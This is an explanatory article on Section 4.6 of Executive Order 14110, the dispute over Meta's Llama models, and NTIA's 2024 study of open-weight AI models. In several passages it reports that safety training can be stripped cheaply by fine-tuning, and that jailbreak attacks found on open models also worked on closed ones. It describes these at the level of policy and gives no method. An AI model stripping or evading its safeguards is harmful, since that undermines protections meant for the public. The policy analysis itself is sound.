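# Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110: the mandate for a US government study of open-weight AI models

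## The Llama releases and the dispute over open model weights in 2023

Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the US Commerce Department to study powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. The department, acting through its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had 270 days to consult the public and send the President a report with policy recommendations. The section itself imposed no restrictions. Earlier that year, two language models from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had gone into wide circulation, the first through a leak, and companies, senators and academics had argued about whether that was wise.

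### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the outputs. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of computing alone at $10 million to $100 million for a leading model in 2023. The finished weights usually fit in less than 256 gigabytes, so nearly anyone can copy a file that only a few organisations can afford to produce. Running the model also takes a separate program, the inference code, which other developers can easily write themselves.

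Models of this kind, called foundation models, learn from broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new data and costs far less than the original training. Developers themselves use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant and to train it to decline harmful requests. The model's safeguards consist of this safety training and filters on its inputs and outputs.

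Users of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, send their requests to a company's servers and never hold the weights. The company can watch for abuse, inspect the data that customers want to use for fine-tuning, and fix a flaw for everyone at once. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights. Anyone with the skill can then modify the model, including its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the model or see what people do with it, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it, which malicious users have good reason not to do. People can also run the model on their own machines, without sharing their data with a third party. NTIA later listed this privacy among the benefits of open weights, though it is also available to fraudsters.

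### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (in effect, the weights, or the numbers that make up the model). It planned to offer the models under a noncommercial licence and grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). The models were attractive because they performed well for their size. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. The largest version was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, which Google and its DeepMind laboratory had not released.

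The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March someone uploaded the weights to the web forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share a file directly with one another, and copies soon spread through AI communities, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. Fortune (2023) reported a few days later that the leak had intensified the debate over open and closed AI research, and that Meta did not intend to stop publishing its work.

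On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, the two senior members of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. They acknowledged that full access to a model permits kinds of testing that closed systems do not readily allow, and that concentrating AI expertise in a few firms could entrench the incumbents. But they said Meta should have foreseen the spread of the weights (they put the word "leak" in quotation marks) and appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment beforehand. They argued that the owner of a centralised model can adapt it as abuse appears, whereas a published model stays available to criminals permanently.

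The senators' comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT was weaker evidence than it looked. They reported that LLaMA wrote a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. But LLaMA was a raw pretrained model, and ChatGPT was a finished product with extensive safety training. The test showed the effect of omitting that training, which a company could also do with a closed model.

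The senators asked Meta nine questions, including whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers instead of giving them the weights, and whether it had any policy for withholding models above a certain capability or size. Answers were due on 15 June. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science but otherwise declined to comment.

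Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2. This time anyone who accepted the licence could have the weights, for commercial use as well as research. In its announcement, Meta cited more than 100,000 requests from researchers for the first model. Llama 2 came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a raw version and a version tuned for conversation. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLAMA 2* that Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but held it back because it lacked time to "red team" it, or have testers attack it in search of faults.

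Meta published Llama 2's weights, starting code and a long account of its fine-tuning and safety work, but not its training data. It also disclosed less about that data than it had for the first Llama. Meta had listed the first model's data sources with the share of each, down to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, it described two trillion tokens (word fragments) of publicly available text and named no datasets. Llama 2 did not match the best closed models. It scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 86.4 for GPT-4, and 29.9 against 67.0 on a programming test.

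Llama 2's licence also barred commercial use by firms with more than 700 million monthly users, and barred everyone from training other language models on its outputs. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, interpreted these terms as meant to exclude competitors. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling the model open source, since an open-source licence may not discriminate between users or purposes. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* accused Meta of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The licence hardly matters to the argument about risk, since a criminal will ignore it. But the objection is a good reason to call Llama 2 an open-weight model, even though nearly everyone in 2023, including Meta's critics, called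 it open source.

### The exchange at the Senate forum

On 13 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a closed-door meeting of technology executives and their critics. Two anonymous people familiar with the meeting described it to the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Press Herald. They said Tristan Harris, co-founder of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, claimed that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 in a few hours for $800, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. According to the same people, Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Meta declined to comment on the account. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirms on the record that Harris criticised Meta's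 model in front of Zuckerberg.

There was little doubt about the first half of Harris's claim, because researchers had shown by the autumn of 2023 that people could cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The second half was harder to judge. It depended on whether the model's instructions would have helped a would-be attacker more than a search engine could, and neither man offered any evidence on this in the reported account.

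### The case for release

*Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023) is the most compact statement of Meta's position. Zuckerberg argued that an open model would set the world's technical standard and that it should be an American one, warning that the next leading open model was coming out of Abu Dhabi. He also argued that open models would spread economic opportunity. He said Meta could build safeguards into them, and cloud companies could add filters to the versions that "most people will actually use". He added that open-source software was generally safer than closed software because more people examine it and share the fixes.

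The point about filters holds for ordinary customers, but filters do not stop someone who runs the model at home. The point about software security is stronger, and much of the dispute was about it. Zuckerberg also said Meta would reconsider its position if AI systems came close to superintelligence.

Other developers had taken the same side by releasing their own models, among them Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the research group EleutherAI. In the week of the signing, Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning research division and now teaches at Stanford, made a more combative case. Ng said some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to win regulation that would hurt it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, predicted that if the fear-mongering succeeded "a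 small number of companies will control AI". Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* quotes both, along with a reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who wanted at least some rules before the dangerous capabilities arrived. Ng may well be right about some companies' motives, but his charge does not answer the arguments of the several people who were worried and had no product to protect.

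Princeton and Stanford held a workshop on open models that autumn. *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2023) summarises the talks. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI argued that some developers, though not all, must be radically transparent, because many pressing policy questions cannot be answered otherwise. Peter Henderson of Princeton thought government bodies could use open models more easily because they can inspect them more thoroughly. Daniel Ho of Stanford asked what risk foundation models add compared with a world without them, and then whether open ones need any special treatment. Zuckerberg had raised a rough version of this question, known as the question of marginal risk, in his retort to Harris.

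### The case for caution

Seger and colleagues, a group led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, submitted their paper on 29 September, a month before the order. They wrote that open release had so far brought large net benefits and that existing models had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, by which they meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They were concerned about the next generation of models, and cited tests by the AI company Anthropic, whose biosecurity experts judged that language models without safeguards could help someone misuse biology, with effects "likely small today" but possibly real within two to three years.

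Their central argument was against the analogy with software. Bugs in open-source programs are usually quick to fix and the fixes are easy to distribute, so openness helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues expected the reverse for highly capable models. Attackers can fine-tune a model to disable its safeguards and perhaps add dangerous abilities, and they also learn more about possible exploits. Defenders need much time and money to study a model's weaknesses, often find no straightforward fix, and cannot make anyone downstream adopt the fixes they do find. Peter Cihon of GitHub, the code-hosting company, also told the workshop that the software analogy had limits, but went on to propose lighter rules for most open models.

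Both sides of the dispute drew on the same experiments, which tested attacks that get past models' safety training. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who had studied these attacks, concluded at the workshop that nobody could guarantee closed models were more secure than open ones. Researchers had developed the attacks on open-weight models, including Llama 2, and the attacks then worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Seger and colleagues concluded that publishing one model's weights could expose the weaknesses of others. Both inferences are sound. Closed models were less secure than their owners suggested, and open weights had helped researchers find the weaknesses, which helps both attackers and defenders.

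The two sides of the dispute over Llama 2 agreed on more than their public quarrel suggested. Zuckerberg accepted that some future model should perhaps stay closed, and the most careful critics accepted that current ones could be open. They disagreed about how soon dangerous models would arrive and who should decide whether to release them. Zuckerberg treated the decision as Meta's, while Harris complained that the company had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'". Seger and colleagues wanted governments to oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

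### Between full release and full closure

Developers had more than two choices. Seger and colleagues borrow a scale from the researcher Irene Solaiman that runs from fully closed to fully open, and William Isaac of DeepMind made the same point at the workshop. These are the main steps, with models that stood on them in 2023:

| Form of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | DeepMind's Chinchilla |
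| Access through a service | Answers from the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 |
| Gated download | Weights, for approved users only | LLaMA, as Meta planned it |
| Open download | Weights, but not every other component | Llama 2 |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Several proposals sought some of the benefits of openness through options between fully closed and fully open models. In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually and watches for problems. Structured access gives researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers have, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, favoured licences that forbid certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce once the weights are public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters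 after the Senate forum that some things were fine to open and that others in future might not be: "We need to evaluate the models as they go."

LLaMA showed the weakness of gated download. Meta chose this middle course in February, and one recipient defeated it by uploading the weights. Structured access avoids that weakness as long as the developer keeps the weights secure, but researchers then need a company's permission to study its product, which advocates of openness did not want. Seger and colleagues admitted that their alternatives had shortcomings. They also noted that catching up was quickly getting cheaper. Training a model equal to GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and, in theory, about $450,000 two years later. At that rate, withholding a model's weights only delays the spread of its abilities.

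### Why the White House ordered a study

No drafting record of Section 4.6 is public, so it is not known who proposed a study, whether the drafters considered a rule, or how much lobbying influenced them. The closest thing to an explanation comes from an interview on the day of the signing, when Platformer asked Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whether the government had taken a view on open and closed models. "We're definitely watching to see what happens," Prabhakar said. She called open source a powerful engine of innovation whose capacity to spread the technology was "phenomenal", and said she would have described that spread as democratising when she was a venture capitalist and as proliferating when she worked at the Defense Department. She said the administration was still trying to "figure out the path ahead".

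The text of the order (Federal Register, 2023) is consistent with the government being undecided. It called for study of the benefits of open weights as well as the risks, and of voluntary measures as well as regulation. The rest of the order also contained few prohibitions. It required developers of the most powerful new models to share their safety test results with the government, but Heath (2023) pointed out in *What's in Biden's order* that it set up no licensing regime for advanced models and banned none of the riskiest uses. A limit on publishing weights would have been stricter than anything the order required of companies that kept their weights closed.

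## What Section 4.6 ordered and which models it covered

Section 4.6 of *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) has fewer than 300 words. It opens by stating that when the weights of a dual-use foundation model are widely available, "there can be substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". The only example it gives of such a risk is the removal of the model's safeguards.

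### The provision clause by clause

Biden assigned the task to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to act through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, the head of NTIA. Commerce also had to consult the Secretary of State. Biden did not explain why, but the most likely reason is that published weights are immediately available abroad, so any limit on them would need other countries' help. Commerce could choose which other agencies to consult on the report, so the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies had no guaranteed part in it, even though it partly concerned security risks.

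Subsection 4.6(a) required a public consultation with companies, academics, civil society and anyone else with a stake in the matter. It had to cover the risks, benefits and other implications of these models, and suitable policies for them, including:

- the risks from people who fine-tune the models or remove their safeguards
- the benefits to AI innovation and research, including research into AI safety
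- voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage the risks and get the most from the benefits

Subsection 4.6(b) required Commerce to send the President a report on the same matters, with policy and regulatory recommendations, "based on input from the process", so NTIA's evidence would come mainly from what people chose to send it. Biden did not ask NTIA to test any model and gave that kind of work to two other agencies. The Department of Energy was to plan tools for measuring whether models could help with nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and Commerce's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was to write guidelines for red-teaming. Both had the same 270 days as NTIA, so NTIA could not count on having their results in time.

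Section 4.6 placed requirements only on the Secretary of Commerce and did not restrict companies from releasing model weights. The President did not have to act on the resulting report, and Commerce did not have to publish or update it. A separate provision gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to report on models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of regulating their training, deployment, "publication, or use". The President could therefore have received advice from Homeland Security to restrict the release of weights before receiving the Section 4.6 report.

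### The five conditions in Section 3(k)

The study did not cover every open-weight model. It covered dual-use foundation models, which Section 3(k) defines by five conditions. A model has to meet all of them. Llama 2 70B, the largest version of Llama 2, shows how they apply:

| Condition | What it means | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | The data range over many subjects | Yes: two trillion tokens of public text |
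| Generally uses self-supervision | The model learns from raw data, for instance by predicting the next word, without labels from people | Yes |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | A minimum size | Yes: 70 billion |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | General purpose | Yes |
| High performance at seriously dangerous tasks, or easily modified to reach it | See below | Doubtful |

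The top four rows describe almost any large language model, and a developer can check them without running a test. The danger criterion, which concerns tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, is much harder to establish. The order gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk: by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; by enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and by escaping human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The words "such as" introduce the list, so other dangers could also count.

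### Why modification and safeguards matter for open weights

The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the definition from what a model does to what other people could make it do. The developer of a closed model has some control over such changes. It can check the data that customers submit for fine-tuning and mix in examples of safe behaviour, though researchers have removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that the mandate produced, notes that these defences do not work reliably once people have the weights. It cites an experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, without harming the model's performance.

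Under the last sentence of Section 3(k), a model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards that try to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. A developer therefore cannot exempt a model by training it to refuse. This is realistic for open-weight models, because refusals are easy to remove once the weights are public, though it may seem harsh on a closed model whose refusals hold up well.

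Gade and colleagues uncovered abilities that Llama 2 already had. Modifications that add an ability the developer left out are harder to judge. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, an open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, a class that infects humans. The case is evidence that modification is easy, but these viruses are common tools in gene therapy, so it is weak evidence of danger. Biden also didn't specify how to measure "easily", whether in money, skill or time. A developer deciding whether to publish a model would have had to guess what others might later do with it.

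### What "widely available" means

The order defined "model weight" but not "widely available", for which it gave only the example of weights posted publicly on the internet. NTIA opened its consultation with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in which it acknowledged that the phrase had no clear or agreed definition. NTIA asked whether to define it by the level of distribution, and suggested 10,000 entities, a million entities or open publication as possible levels.

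A test based on how many people hold a model's weights would have been hard to apply, because users pass the files among themselves and nobody knows how many people have them. GitHub raised another problem, telling NTIA that most things posted on the internet stay obscure and that weights become widely available only when platforms help people find and share them.

In its report, NTIA counts a model as open if its weights "have been released openly to the public", through a download from the internet or by other mechanisms. The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't require the developer to publish its code or training data. Other mechanisms would include peer-to-peer file sharing, which Mistral AI used to publish its model Mixtral 8x7B.

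The test is less clear about leaks. Section 4.6 depends only on whether weights are widely available, even if the developer didn't intend it, as with the first LLaMA's weights after they leaked in March 2023. NTIA's wording, however, suggests a deliberate release. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights of a leading closed model and posted them online.

### Whether any model met the definition

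NTIA interpreted "tens of billions of parameters" as at least 10 billion, though the plural "tens" could mean at least 20 billion. Llama 2 70B exceeds both thresholds, and NTIA cited it as a model that met the full definition of a dual-use foundation model. The agency also described Mixtral 8x7B as a dual-use foundation model.

Llama 2 and Mixtral may not have been dangerous enough to qualify. NTIA also wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people any help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what they could find on the internet. In an endnote, it mentioned one possible exception, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If NTIA was right, Llama 2 and Mixtral did not "substantially" lower the barrier for non-experts, so Biden's weapons example did not fit them.

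His cyberattack example came closer. NTIA wrote in its main text that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details, while an endnote says more firmly that this had "already" happened. Both passages cite the same news report of findings by the security company CrowdStrike. A tool that collects passwords falls far short of automated attacks on a wide range of targets. The evidence was stronger for closed models, some of which had hacked websites without human help in researchers' tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless expected that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would still depend on human experts in the near term. NTIA concluded that the extra cyber risk from open weights was uncertain. It called the risk of models evading human control "as-yet speculative" and thought such harm would probably require abilities beyond those of any known system.

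NTIA could still have argued that Llama 2 70B met the definition, either because help with phishing and other deception posed a serious risk to national economic security or because someone could easily make the model more dangerous. NTIA thought such help might be the most significant near-term gain for cyberattackers, but it did not work through either argument. In its glossary, it treats "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms while acknowledging that some foundation models have no dual-use capabilities. In practice, NTIA sorted models by size and assumed that the large ones were dangerous.

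Reading the definition loosely was sensible for a study, because a strict reading might have left NTIA with no existing models to write about in July 2024, and the President had asked about potential risks. The same looseness would cause trouble in a regulation. A company that wanted to publish its weights could not tell from Section 3(k) whether a restriction applied to it, and regulators would have to either prove that each model was dangerous or restrict every large one.

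### The parameter floor and Llama 3 8B

The size condition was easy to apply, but it soon became a poor guide to capability. NTIA gave the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, less than six months after Biden signed the order. With 8 billion parameters, the model falls below the minimum size, yet it outperforms Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

NTIA took this comparison from a blog post, but Meta's own papers also support it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) reported scores of 69.4 on MMLU and 72.6 on the programming test HumanEval for Llama 3.1 8B, the July 2024 update of the 8-billion-parameter model. Llama 2 70B had scored 68.9 and 29.9. This comparison favors the newer model because it uses a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama 2 without fine-tuning. Even so, a model that Section 3(k) left out was at least close in performance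 to one that it covered.

Some of the models already being used to cause harm were also too small to be covered. NTIA reported that people were making sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, with open models well below 10 billion parameters. Some biological design tools, with only hundreds of millions of parameters, were also too small, as was Evo, with about 7 billion. NTIA still discussed several of these models and called their exclusion a limitation of its report.

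Lowering the floor alone would not have solved the problem. NTIA explained in an endnote that cheaper training favours a narrower definition, because more people can produce a powerful model and a rule that covers all of them may become impossible to enforce. But as developers get more ability out of each parameter, models of a given size become more dangerous, which favours a broader definition. NTIA proposed that the government also consider training compute, data, the range of tasks a model can perform and its test results.

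### The reporting duty in Section 4.2

Section 4.2 did bind developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on "potential dual-use foundation models". They had to tell the government about their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-team tests. The duty applied to both open and closed models, and a company that had reported could still publish its weights.

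Commerce was to set the technical conditions under which companies had to report a model. Until it did, they had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses the standard approximation:

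compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is a rough count of the operations per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Llama 2 70B, the sum is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The same method gives these results:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
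| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

The Llama Team reported the same 3.8 × 10^25 for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the approximation works well here. The team listed 1.8 trillion training tokens for Llama 2, rather than the 2 trillion that Touvron and colleagues reported. Using the lower figure would reduce the first estimate only slightly, to about 7.6 × 10^23.

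Llama 2 70B was large enough for NTIA's study but used less than a hundredth of the computing that would have triggered a report to the government. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in the same month as NTIA's report, also fell below the threshold. A model of its kind trained on the same amount of data would have needed more than a trillion parameters to cross it.

The estimates also help explain how Llama 3 8B could rival a model almost nine times its size. Meta trained it on more than seven times as much text, so the two models took nearly the same amount of computing. Only the larger model met the parameter floor, whereas a compute threshold would have treated them alike. Compute is also an incomplete measure, since the Llama Team credited better and more varied data for much of the improvement over Llama 2. In its request for comment, NTIA asked whether the 10^26 cutoff would be useful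 in the long term, particularly for risks from open weights.

### What the order meant for openness

The day after the signing, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that the order seemed, on balance, to be good news for people who favour openness. They had long been sceptical of licensing AI developers, and were relieved that Biden had neither required licences nor made developers liable for what others do with their models. Serious enough liability, they argued, would amount to a ban on publishing weights. They did not see the reporting duty as a serious obstacle, because every open model at the time was well below 10^26 operations. Llama 2 70B, for example, was well below that figure.

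Narayanan and colleagues were less sure that the threshold would do much for safety. They doubted that compute, or any other criterion fixed in advance, could predict how risky a particular model would be. They also noted that people can cheaply fine-tune a published model to behave very differently, and don't have to register the result. This was a gap because removing safeguards, the one risk that Biden named in Section 4.6, can cost less than $200, while the threshold in Section 4.2 covers only enormous training runs.

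Narayanan and colleagues also predicted that if reporting became a burden, some developers would keep their models just below the threshold. The Llama Team said it chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B because it made about the best use of Meta's computing budget, though the model might look like an example of this behavior.

Their main complaint was a "glaring absence" of transparency requirements. Apart from red-team results, developers did not have to disclose how they had evaluated their models, what data they had used, or how people were using the models. Section 4.6 also gave NTIA no power to demand information from developers, and the reports under Section 4.2 would not cover any of the open models then in existence.

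## The 270-day study and NTIA's recommendations

Biden's deadline gave NTIA until 26 July 2024 to consult the public and write its report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
| 13 December 2023 | NTIA holds its first public event on open models |
| 26 February 2024 | NTIA publishes its request for comment |
| 27 March 2024 | Comments close |
| 23 July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B |
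| 26 July 2024 | The 270 days end |
| 30 July 2024 | NTIA publishes its report |

NTIA took 119 days to publish its questions, gave the public 30 days to answer, and had 121 days left to write the report. It published the report four days after the deadline, but the report is dated only "July 2024", so it is unclear whether the President received it on time. The report was already out of date when it appeared, because Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B in the week of the deadline and NTIA had drawn its examples from older models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B.

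The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group that later argued against broad restrictions, hosted the December event. In its announcement, NTIA (2023) promised to look for policies that would serve both safety and broad access. The request for comment (Federal Register, 2024) had nine numbered questions with 39 lettered parts. NTIA asked how long open models take to match closed ones, whether anyone could regain control of published weights and at what cost, and whether sites that host models should refuse models that fail safety standards. It also asked whether particular people or organisations should be denied access.

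NTIA had received 332 written comments by 5 April (NTIA, 2024). Anyone could send one, so the total does not show how public opinion was divided.

### The case against restrictions

Meta repeated Zuckerberg's argument that the world's standard open model should be American. It compared restrictions on publishing weights to export controls on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government later abandoned. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, also cited encryption and predicted that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risk. The comparison is good evidence that software is hard to contain, but it doesn't show whether some models are dangerous enough to make trying worthwhile.

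Meta also called the security of closed models an illusion, because thieves can steal the weights, and only the developer would then know enough about the model to limit the damage. It cited the arrest that March of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Its claim that open and closed models were converging was weaker. Meta's example was Llama 2, which beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, but GPT-3 was three years older and OpenAI had long since replaced it.

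Meta conceded that safety problems can be harder to fix in open models and that some models should stay closed. It had released only a demonstration and a paper for AudioBox, a sound generator that people could use to impersonate voices, and had withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It wanted developers to keep making these decisions case by case, guided by common tests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

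CDT (2024) put more weight on outsiders' ability to examine a model. Auditors of a closed model can usually only send it inputs and read the outputs, but auditors who have the weights can trace which parts of an input led to a given answer. CDT cited a study of racial bias in which GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants whose statements were in African American English. The researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because OpenAI's service provided too little information about how the model selected words.

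CDT concluded that nobody had yet adequately shown that existing or imminent open models added substantially to the risks from other technology. It also noted that researchers had broken the safeguards of both Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning them on fewer than 100 harmful examples, using OpenAI's own service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This narrows the difference between open and closed models but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI can still screen what its customers submit.

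### The case for restrictions

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommended that the government become better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive, and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) made a narrower proposal. The centre accepted that the few small studies available had found no statistically significant advantage for people planning a biological attack with a language model over people using a search engine. But in one of these studies, by OpenAI, experts with GPT-4 had scored higher on all five measures. A small study can miss a real effect, and the models were improving quickly. The centre also knew of no published study of models trained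 specifically on virology papers, or of language models combined with biological design tools.

Johns Hopkins therefore called the abilities of current models "a poor proxy" for those of later ones and urged the government to plan ahead. Its proposal covered only models that could make it substantially easier to produce a virus, extinct or new, that could start a pandemic. It asked the government to consider whether targeted export controls on these models might be justified in future. CDT and Johns Hopkins agreed about most of the existing evidence but disagreed about whether a government should wait for more before preparing restrictions.

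### The marginal risk test

Meta, CDT and Johns Hopkins all told NTIA to consider marginal risk. A group of scholars writing for Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, defined this as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or older technologies such as search engines. NTIA turned the idea into three conditions, which it applied to benefits as well as risks:

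- The risk is greater when a dual-use foundation model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, including AI models that fall outside the order's definition.
- The risk comes from future open models and exceeds the risk from weights that are already public.

The comparison with weights already public matters mainly for proposals to restrict release, since a restriction cannot recall files that people already have.

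Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money, shows how the test works. A new open model that writes such emails adds no marginal risk if closed chatbots write them just as readily, smaller models already write them well, or an equally good open model is already available. Meta used similar reasoning to argue for better protection of email and logins instead of limits on language models.

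The test is fair to open models because it stops regulators from blaming them for dangers that closed models share. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so several releases could each add a little risk and together add a great deal. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

NTIA did not apply the conditions consistently either. Its clearest finding of marginal risk concerned sexual images of children and non-consenting adults made with open image models. These models were too small to meet the order's definition, and the weights of at least one, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were already public. A literal reading of the conditions would have excluded this harm, but NTIA was right to include it because people were already suffering from it.

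### What NTIA found

NTIA found that no current model gave more help with weapons than the internet, but cautioned that information may not be an attacker's main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA could not tell how much easier it would be to modify a future open model to help with weapons than to trick a closed one into helping. It was also unsure how open models would affect cyberattacks. Attackers already had free tools and might see little reason to change their methods, while defenders could adapt open models to their own networks.

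The benefits to research were easier to establish. Open weights let academics and non-profits study large models they could never afford to train, and NTIA considered access to weights necessary, though not sufficient, for most useful testing. It expected open weights to do less for competition between leading developers, where the cost of computing determines who can take part. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on graphics processors in 2024, while the request for a national AI research resource was $2.6 billion over six years. Smaller companies would benefit by building products on other firms' models, but NTIA warned that many such products could make the industry look more competitive than it was.

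Two foreign policy aims also conflicted. Publishing the weights of American models could help rival countries avoid the effects of US limits on chip exports, since they would get a finished model without needing the chips to train it. But it could also encourage other countries to build on American technology.

NTIA could not conclude whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed the benefits. It also acknowledged that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future releases, because most research covered models already released. Johns Hopkins had made much the same point in its submission and used it to argue for a more cautious policy.

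### Three options

NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict the release of weights through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. It could monitor models and prepare to respond. Or it could accept openness, and perhaps promote it with subsidies and purchasing rules.

NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them for the time being, but keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. It argued that a ban would prevent much of the research needed to judge the risks, might drive talent and investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters had also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, because it would leave the government less able to understand or reduce the risks.

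The evidence was inconclusive, so the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof. NTIA put it on those who wanted restrictions. The main argument against this is that releasing a model's weights, unlike restricting them, is irreversible. NTIA's choice was still reasonable in 2024, because a ban on large open models would have had certain and immediate drawbacks, to prevent harms that nobody had yet demonstrated. The irreversibility argument becomes stronger as models become more capable.

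The recommendations gave Meta and CDT the result they most wanted. The Center for AI Policy got better monitoring but no limits on high-risk weights, and the export controls that Johns Hopkins had raised remained a possibility. NTIA did not specify how much evidence would change its recommendations. In one passage the risks would have to "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits, and in another "substantially".

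### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it

NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, so the agency devoted much of its plan to building that capacity.

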